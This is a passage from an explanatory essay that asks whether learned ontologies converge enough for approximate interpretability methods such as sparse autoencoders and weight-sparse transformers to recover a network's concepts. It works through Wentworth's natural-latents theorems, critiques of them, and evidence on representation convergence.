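# Do natural ontologies converge enough for approximate interpretability methods to recover them?

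## The argument and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A network that predicts text or labels images holds some model of the world behind its data. That model has an *ontology*, which is the set of concepts or variables, and the relations between them, that the network uses to represent things. Training produces the ontology without anyone writing it by hand, and spreads it over millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

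To find the concepts, researchers have to guess what form they take. They might assume that each concept is a direction in a high-dimensional space, or that only a few concepts matter for any one sentence. A method built on such an assumption is an *interpretability design*, and the assumption will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. How much the error matters depends partly on whether the world has a *natural ontology*, a set of concepts that the world's structure favours, so that many different learners would arrive at it. If it does, some researchers expect a roughly right guess to lead to the right concepts anyway, while others expect it to give a confused result.

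### A map of New York

In November 2025 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the theory of abstraction, wrote a dialogue about this disagreement. He argues as himself against two invented characters, who both want to stop analyzing trained networks and instead train networks that people can interpret from the start.

Simplicio proposes decision trees, in which each answer to a simple question leads to the next question, so a person can follow any decision from top to bottom. Trees are also fully general in principle. Simplicio would train a network in the shape of a tree, or train several and mix them. Wentworth answers that the field has already tried this with random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees and were popular in the 2000s. They performed poorly by today's standards, and they weren't readable either. Someone who dug around in a forest could find interpretable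 pieces, as one can in a modern network, but could not look at the whole and see what it was doing.

When Simplicio offers to tweak the idea, Wentworth compares him to someone who draws a map of New York City without looking at the city or at any existing map. The map is wrong, and adjusting it without looking doesn't fix it. In Wentworth's view, the world already has a preferred ontology, and a designer who chooses trees because they are easy to read is like a mapmaker who chooses a street plan because it is easy to draw.

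Sophisticus, the better-informed character, proposes sparsity, which means pushing most of the numbers inside the network to zero so that only a few are left to explain. His simplest version adds a penalty on the network's activations. Wentworth replies that people have surely tried this and that the results were never very compelling. Sophisticus then suggests clustering the activations, penalising membership in many clusters at once, and adding a second penalty on the weights to offset a side effect of the first. Wentworth asks what anyone has observed about the world that makes the second penalty part of its ontology.

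Sophisticus's one observation is that much of the world is sparse in the informational sense. Wentworth agrees but denies that this justifies Sophisticus's design. General sparsity does not single out a formula for sparsity or favour a clustering algorithm, nor does it show that this architecture's activations are the right thing to make sparse. Each of these choices has to be checked by observation, like a street on a map.

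Sophisticus then uses Wentworth's position against him. Wentworth believes that natural ontologies are convergent, meaning that different learners end up with the same one. If so, learners built somewhat differently must still arrive at the same concepts, and a design that is nearly right should learn concepts close to the right ones. Its designers can improve it from there.

This is a good reply, and it deserves a fuller answer than it gets in the dialogue. The answer there is that anyone with feedback good enough to come close would already have a much clearer picture than the field has, and that a failed design yields only the fact that it failed. Both speakers accept that ontologies converge, and Wentworth is trying to prove when they must in his theoretical work on what he calls natural latents. They disagree about how useful an approximate picture of the shared ontology is.

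### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The layer's outputs are its *activations*, which the network computes anew for each input. One position in a layer's output is a *neuron*. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the layers also share a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from its channels and adds to them.

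A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The standard explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which treats a *feature*, the unit that is supposed to stand for one concept, as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a particular combination of neurons, so a concept doesn't need its own neuron. In *superposition*, a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

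The geometry behind this is simple. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles to one another. It has room for many more that are nearly at right angles, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes the hypothesis in just these terms. Suppose the network adds up its active features, each with strength $a_i$ along a direction $f_i$ of length one:

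$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

To read off feature $j$, project $x$ onto its direction:

$$f_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the answer. The rest is interference from the other features, and it stays small as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular or few of the other features are active.

An example with two neurons and three features shows how this works and how it fails. The features are represented by three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes all three readings correct. If two features are active at strength 1, each reads as $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so they can still be identified but their measured strength is halved.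 If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active.

Superposition therefore helps a network only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes toy experiments that support this, in which small, simple ReLU networks packed more features into the same neurons as the features became sparser. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks. Most of the tools described below nonetheless assume that something like this picture is right.

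### Two ways to impose sparsity

If a network has mixed many sparse features into fewer neurons, perhaps a second network can unmix them. This is the idea behind the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe briefly in *Position*. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. In an SAE, the middle layer can be wider than the input, but only a few of its entries can be active at once. SAEs are designed this way because a whole body of text spans a vast number of concepts, while any one sentence contains very few.

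An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from the network under study. An encoder turns it into a longer list of strengths $z$, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, or *dictionary feature*, and $z$ records how much of each one to use. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to minimise

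$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the *L1 norm*, adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in $z$. The number $\lambda$ sets how hard to push for sparsity.

The L1 penalty is needed because a dictionary with more entries than neurons can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. In the example with three directions in a plane, the directions sum to zero, so the first feature alone gives the same activation as twice the first plus one of each of the others. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the simple version and $4\lambda$ for the padded one, so training favours the simple one.

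Once the SAE is trained, researchers look at the passages that activate a dictionary feature most strongly and try to name what they share, often using a language model. Early work on a small one-layer language model found dictionary features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. A dictionary feature can have a clear description and still be an artefact of the dictionary rather than a feature that the network itself uses.

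The design relies on many guesses, some of them rather arbitrary. It assumes that concepts are directions, that they combine by addition, and that few are active at a time. Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, although, as *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* acknowledges, the number of features that models use remains poorly understood. Another choice is the L1 norm, which Wentworth singles out for criticism. It is a convenient stand-in for counting the active entries, but it grows with their size as well as their number. For a single active feature of true strength $a$, with a dictionary entry of length one in exactly the right direction, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the estimated strength. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so every strength comes out too low by the same amount, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$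 disappears.

A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. This removes the shrinkage but introduces a different assumption, that the same maximum number of concepts applies to every piece of text, from a stray comma to a dense line of argument. The general case for sparsity is not enough to show which method is better. Wentworth is plainly right that these details go beyond the evidence for them, but we still need to find out how much harm they do.

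Researchers can also build sparsity into the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models on Python code so that nearly all the weights are zero. They limit the *L0 norm*, the number of nonzero weights. They start with a fully dense network and tighten the limit during training. After every training step, they keep the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

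A neuron in an ordinary transformer can read from every channel of the residual stream, while one in a weight-sparse transformer can read from or write to only a few. This discourages the network from spreading a concept across many channels, and is meant to produce smaller and more legible *circuits*, the subsets of components and connections that carry out particular tasks. Gao and colleagues report finding such circuits, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim of legibility to many of the individual nonzero weights.

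This design also has arbitrary details. The training procedure leaves the same fraction of non-zero entries in every matrix, which is very unlikely to match the structure of Python code exactly. Gao and colleagues also mildly limit activations, so that about one in four is non-zero wherever the network reads or writes. Like the SAE, the weight-sparse transformer is an *approximate design*, meaning that its assumption is partly right and partly wrong.

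### The argument in three premises

Sophisticus makes his case in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it needs three premises.

1. Convergence: different learners that train on the same world arrive at nearly the same ontology.
2. Tolerance: that robustness extends to errors in the researcher's guess, so an approximate design still recovers the ontology.
3. Correction: where an approximate design misses, its results show enough to improve the guess.

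The conclusion is that researchers can start from a roughly right assumption and work their way to the concepts that networks use. *Recovery* means finding those concepts, allowing for harmless differences such as the order a tool lists them in or the scale it measures them on.

The convergence premise would be false if two networks could predict the same data equally well using concepts that don't translate into one another. It would be partly false if networks shared broad concepts, such as which animals resemble which, but divided up the details differently, and the argument might then hold only for the broad concepts. The argument also needs networks to match because of the world they learned about, whereas two transformers trained on the same web pages by the same procedure may match because of the procedure.

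Tolerance can fail even if convergence is perfect. If every network had exactly the same features, a tool with a slightly wrong assumption might still return blends or fragments of them, with no entry that matches any real feature. Replacing a count of active entries with the sum of their sizes looks like a small change, but a small change to a formula can move its optimum a long way. In some estimation problems, a slightly wrong assumption does little harm. For example, a straight line fitted to mildly curved data still gives about the right slope. In others, the result is harder to predict. A clustering algorithm set to find four groups where there are five may merge two and leave the other three intact, or it may cut across all five.

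The correction premise fails if different mistakes produce the same kind of messy results, because the researcher then learns only that something is wrong. Wentworth has this case in mind. The premise also fails if a wrong design returns neat, nameable concepts that the network does not use, because the researcher then sees no failure and has no reason to change the design. Wentworth does not discuss this second case in the dialogue, but it seems at least as worrying.

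Tolerance and feedback can partly substitute for each other. If tolerance holds only in part, so that an early design finds some of the concepts and garbles the rest, good feedback could let researchers correct the errors. If tolerance held completely, there would be little to correct. Without convergence, researchers could still in principle recover the private ontology of a single odd network, but they would have no reason to expect what they learned to help with the next one.

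Optimists such as Sophisticus think that crude assumptions like sparsity already bring researchers closer to the true concepts than raw neurons do, and that adding and testing more constraints will bring them closer still. Pessimists such as Wentworth think that an ontology has far too many details to find by guess and check, and that researchers need ways to gather evidence about those details before they build anything on them.

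### Where the error sits

Sophisticus infers tolerance from convergence in one step. How well that inference holds depends on whether the design is a *reading tool* or a *training constraint*. Researchers apply a reading tool, such as an SAE, to a trained network. They build a training constraint into the architecture or the training objective, as in the weight-sparse transformer.

With a training constraint, the researcher's guess changes the learner. Write $O(L)$ for the ontology at which a learner $L$ arrives, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of learners that converge. The convergence premise is then

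$$O(L) \approx O(L') \quad \text{for all } L, L' \in \mathcal{C}$$

A constraint turns $L$ into a new learner $L_c$. If $L_c$ still belongs to $\mathcal{C}$, it learns the same ontology as every other learner in $\mathcal{C}$, despite errors in the guess. In this case, robustness across learners is directly relevant to the argument, and the inference Sophisticus marks with "so" is nearly sound.

This nearly follows, but membership in $\mathcal{C}$ can't be assumed. There is no reason to expect a learner too weak to model the world to share the ontology of learners that can, and a severe constraint can make a network that weak. Gao and colleagues find that sparser weights reduce capability at a given model size. A mild constraint avoids this loss but may leave the network as tangled as before. The constrained network must also hold the shared ontology *in a form people can read*, which convergence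 does not ensure. A network could have all the right concepts but store them in a superposition that people can't untangle. Interpretability research exists because most researchers suspect that ordinary networks do something like this.

With a reading tool, the network $N$ is finished and its ontology $O(N)$ is whatever it is. The error lies in the tool. If $R_g$ is a tool built on a guess $g$, then tolerance requires

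$$R_g(N) \approx O(N) \quad \text{whenever } g \text{ is approximately right}$$

and this does not follow from anything about $\mathcal{C}$. That many networks share an ontology is a fact about networks. It may give researchers confidence that there is something definite in $N$ to find, but it cannot make a faulty instrument find it.

An SAE can learn dictionary entries that don't match the network's features. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, each with strength 1. Representing the pair with two dictionary entries adds $2\lambda$ to the training loss. A single entry that points midway between them can represent the pair with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about $1.41\lambda$. If the pair is common enough and the dictionary has room, training will favour an entry for the combination, although the network has no such feature. This would be true even if every network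 kept the two concepts separate.

An SAE is a learner too, but it learns about the world only indirectly, through a network's activations, and its designers chose its objective for their own purposes. SAEs with the same penalty might all agree on the same fused entry, so convergence among them would not be enough. For tools that read networks, the argument also needs some reason to think that the best answer under a slightly wrong objective is close to the features the network uses. Gao and colleagues raise a related worry about earlier work that describes a network's computations in terms of such learned dictionaries. They suggest that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms.

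Some designs belong to both kinds because they constrain a new model in order to interpret an existing one. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small maps, called *bridges*, that translate between the two at each layer. The training objective rewards the sparse model for computing what the dense one computes, and the researchers hope that people can then read the sparse model as a stand-in. Even if the sparse model were perfectly legible, they would still have to show that it uses the dense model's concepts to reach its outputs.

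## What makes an ontology natural, and what the theorems guarantee

The convergence premise needs a reason to think the world itself leads learners to the same concepts. The clearest account of how this could happen comes from the physics of gases.

### What survives in a box of gas

Suppose an observer measures the position and velocity of every molecule in a sealed box, as precisely as any instrument allows, and tries to predict where the molecules will go. Each collision multiplies the measurement error. If one collision made the error ten times larger, an error of one part in ten billion would overwhelm the prediction after ten collisions. Molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, so the prediction would fail within nanoseconds.

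Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. After a short time, an observer can use only these quantities to predict the gas. In *The Plan*, his annual research update, Wentworth (2025) treats this as a standard example of a natural abstraction. An *abstraction* is a summary that discards most of a system's detail and keeps what helps with prediction, and it is natural in the same sense as an ontology. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be limited to the same quantities, because the chaos in the gas has erased all other useful information.

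Nate Soares, who has criticised Wentworth's mathematics at length, likes this picture. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), he points out that a slightly cleverer observer does not discover another quantity that predicts the gas a little better, because there is nothing useful to find between the few conserved quantities and a perfect simulation. Physical laws do not conserve properties such as the width of a window, but the hope is that concepts such as trees and windows are at least somewhat like energy in this respect.

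In the strong version of the hypothesis, the world has one correct set of abstractions, and every capable learner ends up with it. In the weak version, there is a fairly small stock of useful abstractions, and which ones a learner acquires depends on what it sees and needs. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's program, describes something closer to the weak version, in which most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would learn the concept from a few examples.

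Chan, Lang and Jenner add that the set of concepts has to be roughly discrete. A learner modeling a gear with rotational speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$ could track those two quantities, or it could track a mixture $\alpha\omega + \beta T$ for any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If all the mixtures served equally well, every learner might settle on a slightly different one, and researchers would have no crisp concept to look for.

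Sophisticus can accept the weak version, but a method could then return a natural concept that the network under study doesn't use, such as the gear's temperature when the network tracks only its speed. Agreement on the set of concepts would not reveal this mistake.

### Same predictions, different insides

Even a shared world does not obviously lead to shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. For example, two forecasters might notice that two thermometers in a room always agree. One explains this by a room temperature that drives both readings, while the other has no concept of room temperature and uses the first reading to predict the second. Because they make the same predictions, no future reading will show that either is wrong.

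In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one forecaster can be sure that a concept translates into another's terms. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models cover at least two observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the states of two separate chunks of a gas. Each model also contains a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the observed ones. Alice's latent variable, $\Lambda^A$, can differ arbitrarily from Bob's, $\Lambda^B$.

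Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions about the agents. First, the agents agree on the observables, so that Alice's model $M^A$ and Bob's model $M^B$ assign the same probability to every outcome:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

They also assume *mediation*, which means that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the two observables. Once someone knows the latent, learning $X_1$ gives no further help in predicting $X_2$:

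$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Temperature mediates between distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium. The molecules in one chunk carry information about those in another only because both chunks have the same temperature.

The remaining condition, *redundancy*, applies to the concept that Alice wants to translate. A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Temperature meets this condition too, at least approximately, because a thermometer in any chunk of the gas gives the same reading. A *natural latent* is one that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

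The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of $\Lambda$, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent. But redundancy makes both equal to $\Lambda'$. A variable that is independent of itself can't vary, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

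Now suppose that Alice's latent is natural and therefore redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it determines Alice's. Alice needs to know nothing else about how Bob thinks. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, under these assumptions, only natural latents offer this guarantee. The guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of any mediator Bob chooses. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, like the forecaster who uses one thermometer to predict the other. $X_1$ is a mediator because, once it is known, it provides no further information about $X_2$. Bob could equally choose $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

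### How much error the theorem tolerates

Real concepts rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average number of bits that someone who knows $X$ still needs in order to specify $Y$. It is zero when $X$ determines $Y$, and one when $X$ leaves $Y$ as uncertain as a fair coin flip. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is an upper limit on $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is a limit on how much information $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda$ is known. The theorem then becomes

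$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

To see where the three terms come from, suppose that someone knows $\Lambda$ and wants to know $\Lambda'$. If we also give them $X_1$, at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of $\Lambda'$ remain unknown. $X_1$ can help by revealing something about $X_2$, which contributes at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, and by filling in the part of $\Lambda'$ that $X_2$ leaves open, which contributes at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits. Adding the three terms bounds how much of $\Lambda'$ is unknown to someone who has only $\Lambda$.

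In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly and $\epsilon_{\text{med}} = 0$. The first median is approximately redundant because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

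The calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, and coins within 0.03 of one half make up about 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, the second batch is a poor predictor of which side came up more often in the first. That leaves roughly one bit unknown in 6% of cases, or about 0.06 bits on average.

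The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is somewhat loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

Carol's median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. If the first batch contained 900 heads, she should expect about 900 in the second, but she couldn't predict that if she knew only that heads were the majority. Under her prior, the two batches share roughly 3.9 bits of information, and knowing which side was the majority accounts for less than one bit of that.

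The bias is a better candidate. In a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell expect the unknown bias to be an approximate natural latent, because the first 500 rolls and the second 500 yield nearly the same estimate. The quality of the approximation depends on how precisely the bias is stated. Estimates from two batches of coin flips will usually match in the first decimal place and differ in the fourth. Carol can round the bias coarsely, which makes it redundant but leaves out information that the batches share, or finely, which keeps that information but means the batches no longer give the same value.

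### Where the guarantee stops

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we fix some quantity that each of them determines. Suppose two sensors each show 0 or 1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. Every combination of readings can occur, so the only quantity that each sensor determines is a constant. Fixing a constant leaves the sensors correlated, so they have no exact natural latent.

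The obvious explanation is a hidden true state, which each sensor misreports about 5% of the time. This state mediates perfectly, but each sensor alone leaves about 0.3 bits of it unknown. The theorem then allows a mismatch of up to 0.6 bits with another agent's mediator, which is a weak guarantee when the whole concept contains only one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents in more favorable systems, such as processes in which one component almost never changes while everything else gets thoroughly scrambled. An early snapshot and a late one then share almost nothing but the stable component. We don't yet know how much of what networks learn about is like this and how much is like the two sensors.

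The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply if Bob is a network weakened by a training constraint. Weight-sparse transformers, for example, are weaker than dense ones of the same size. Such a network may lack the information that Alice's concept requires.

Nearly equal predictions also don't guarantee similar natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell raised this problem in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose two instruments each print a million binary digits per run. Alice is certain that both will always print zeros. On each run, Bob gives that a 99.9% chance, and a 0.1% chance that both will print the same random string. In an ordinary run, their forecasts hardly differ. But Alice's natural latent is a constant, while Bob's is the string, which carries about a thousand bits on average. One commenter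 on the post doubted that agents trained on somewhat different real data would differ in this way. The commenter may be right, but the theorem doesn't settle the question.

The mediation and redundancy errors measure how far the variables in Alice's and Bob's models fall short of being natural. But Sophisticus needs to tolerate researchers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen sparsity penalty, and no term in the bound corresponds to those. The tolerance premise would need a different kind of theorem, from the study of when data and assumptions together leave only one answer (*identifiability*).

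Finally, the guarantee places only weak conditions on Bob's latent. It can be $X_1$ itself, and $X_1$ could be the raw pixels of half a photograph. If each half shows enough of a bicycle to determine its color, then Bob's pixels determine the color, and the theorem holds. But Bob has done nothing to extract the color, so whoever wants to translate Alice's concept into his terms has to do all of the extraction. In an interpretability setting, learning that a network's concepts are some function of its raw input would not help us find those concepts.

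### Information without an encoding

Two agents can also share exactly the same information but organise it differently. Let $a$ be 1 if a passage is in French and $b$ be 1 if it is a question, with each 0 otherwise. Suppose each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. Alice stores $(a, b)$. Bob stores $(a,\; a \oplus b)$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", so his second entry is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1.

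Alice can compute Bob's pair from hers, and Bob can recover $b$ by combining his two entries in the same way:

$$a \oplus (a \oplus b) = b$$

Both pairs contain the same two bits. If Alice's pair is a natural latent over some observables, so is Bob's, because mediation and redundancy depend only on the information a latent contains.

Alice has an entry for questions and Bob doesn't. His second entry alone gives no information about whether the passage is a question, and no cut-off on a weighted sum of his two entries separates questions from other passages. A tool built to read each concept as a direction would find "question" in Alice's latents and miss it in Bob's, even though the two are equivalent under the theorem.

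Chan, Lang and Jenner give a more extreme case. In cryptography, a *one-way permutation* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores the output of such a function applied to Alice's latent, he has all of her information, but nobody could translate it back in a reasonable time. People who hope that a network shares our concepts mean that translation would be fairly easy, but information theory alone cannot express how easy translation is.

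Wentworth accepted this criticism at once and said he was already working on it. He still lists it as an open problem in *The Plan*, where he writes that natural latents reveal a lot about which information needs to be passed around, but much less about how to represent it. The same post also mentions that an ontology includes the relations between its variables, which the theory does not supply. The theory might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables in a gas law without giving the law itself.

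Wentworth has a partial answer to the encoding problem, which is to look at several parts of a system instead of only two. Suppose that $a$ is readable from parts 1 and 2, that $b$ is readable from parts 3 and 4, and that the parts have nothing else in common. Then the natural latent over parts 1 and 2 is $a$ alone, and the natural latent over parts 3 and 4 is $b$ alone. No single part determines $a \oplus b$, so it isn't natural over any pair of them. The structure of the system therefore favors Alice's way of dividing up the information over Bob's. Wentworth's example is an electronic circuit, which this approach can sometimes break down into separate wires and transistors.

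This works only when different concepts can be recovered from different parts of the system. Any patch of the gear reveals both its speed and its temperature, so comparing patches can't distinguish those two variables from mixtures of them. A second gear that meshes with the first might help separate them, if the teeth tie the two speeds together while the temperatures diverge. Two concepts that always appeared together could not be separated this way. Even when the method succeeds in showing how information is divided up in the world, it doesn't guarantee that a network stores the pieces separately.

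Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is a recent alternative. Abram Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares its goals and methods to those of Wentworth's research. It addresses the question of division more directly, because it is about how to organise a description of the world into conceptual parts. As *Condensation and relevance* explains, it too starts from agents who agree on a few given variables, and the aim is to show that under further assumptions they will also share abstract concepts.

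### Objections to the program

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review two years before the 2025 theorem. Some of their objections have since weakened, but their concern that redundancy depends on the choice of variables has not. For example, if two particles are always either both near $+1$ or both near $-1$, each with a little independent jitter, the position of either particle reveals which side the pair is on, so this information is redundant. Physicists often describe such a system by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them instead. In those variables, only the center of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles have not changed.

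Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into variables, because physical influences are local. Sensible variables describe small patches of space and time without mixing distant ones. How one describes the inside of each patch doesn't affect the result. One reviewer was unconvinced, since the center of mass of many particles mixes distant patches and is still a very reasonable thing to track. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on *some* way to break the world into observables.

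The locality argument seems fairly strong for gears and gases. It is harder to apply to a language model, which learns from text. The parts of a text might be words, sentences or the two halves of a document, and different choices could make different concepts natural.

Another objection was that the early theorems concerned infinite limits. In Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, a message passes along an endless chain of variables, and in the limit each piece of information either survives perfectly or disappears. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that most interesting abstractions involve information that travels only a limited distance. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could reach another galaxy.

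Soares ran into the same difficulty with a related theorem, which he could make sense of only for infinitely many variables. He had hoped to use it to learn about windows, but there are only finitely many of them. He also constructed an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, so one could not simply treat a large finite system as almost infinite. Wentworth later admitted in the comments that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection because it needs only two observables and has an error bound that one can calculate, as the coin example shows.

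Soares had another complaint, which the newer work doesn't resolve. Wentworth had used a theorem that, roughly, data must follow a simple kind of distribution if a small summary captures everything they reveal about an underlying quantity. Soares objected that this assumes a small summary exists, when the interesting question is when such summaries exist and why they seem to exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The theorem about natural latents likewise assumes that a natural latent exists, and the paper relies on informal examples to suggest that many do.

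Soares also suspects that once we relax the definition enough to include windows, there will be many natural abstractions. Which of them a mind pays attention to would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. This is the weak version of the hypothesis, but with a large set of natural abstractions instead of a small one. It would be a problem for Sophisticus, because different networks could all have natural concepts and still have few in common.

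No theorem shows that learners end up using natural abstractions, and this is the most important gap for the convergence premise. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out this gap in 2023. They added that none of the results showed the abstractions to be discrete or low-dimensional, and advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for the main claims. Wentworth mostly agreed, and admitted that he had been overexcited when he called one of those claims basically proven.

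Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments for expecting convergence. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and has limited room to pass information along, would save space by using it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other one. A system that must avoid depending on any single input would tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible, but neither proves anything about gradient descent or any other way of training a network.

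So a network could satisfy every assumption of the theorem without storing the natural latent as a separate concept, just as Bob could keep his pixels. Wentworth and Lorell cite measured similarities between trained networks as a sign that convergence happens in practice, and they offer their mathematics as a foundation for explaining when it must happen.

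## Whether trained networks converge, and on what

No theorem shows that training leads networks to natural latents, so the convergence premise needs evidence from trained networks. The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like those shadows, and if the hypothesis is right, a network that learns enough from either will come to represent the reality behind them.

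Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general networks to come closer to this shared model. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, and fewer representations can do that. A larger network is also more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which would make a large network less likely to learn a complex representation that other networks don't share.

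### Shared neighbors

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number. One may have 768 channels and the other 4,096, and even two copies of the same architecture will arrange their neurons differently if they start from different random weights. What researchers can compare is how each network arranges the same set of items. Huh and colleagues do this by counting shared neighbors. Both networks, $A$ and $B$, process the same $n$ items. For each item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ other items whose activations in $A$ are closest to those of $i$, and define $N_k^B(i)$ in the same way. The *mutual nearest-neighbor score* is

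$$m(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\right|}{k}$$

The score is 1 if every item has the same neighbors in both networks, and 0 if no item has any neighbors in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers use captioned images. The vision model processes each image, the language model processes its caption, and the two count as the same item.

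Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. Models that performed well on more of 19 visual tasks were more alike. They then compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar it was to the vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. They leave open whether the gap between these scores and the maximum of 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

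The neighbor score detects some differences that the theorem about natural latents does not capture, such as the one between Alice's and Bob's representations. Alice records whether a passage is French and whether it is a question, and Bob uses the exclusive-or version. In Alice's representation, the passages closest to an English statement are English questions and French statements. In Bob's, they are English questions and French questions.

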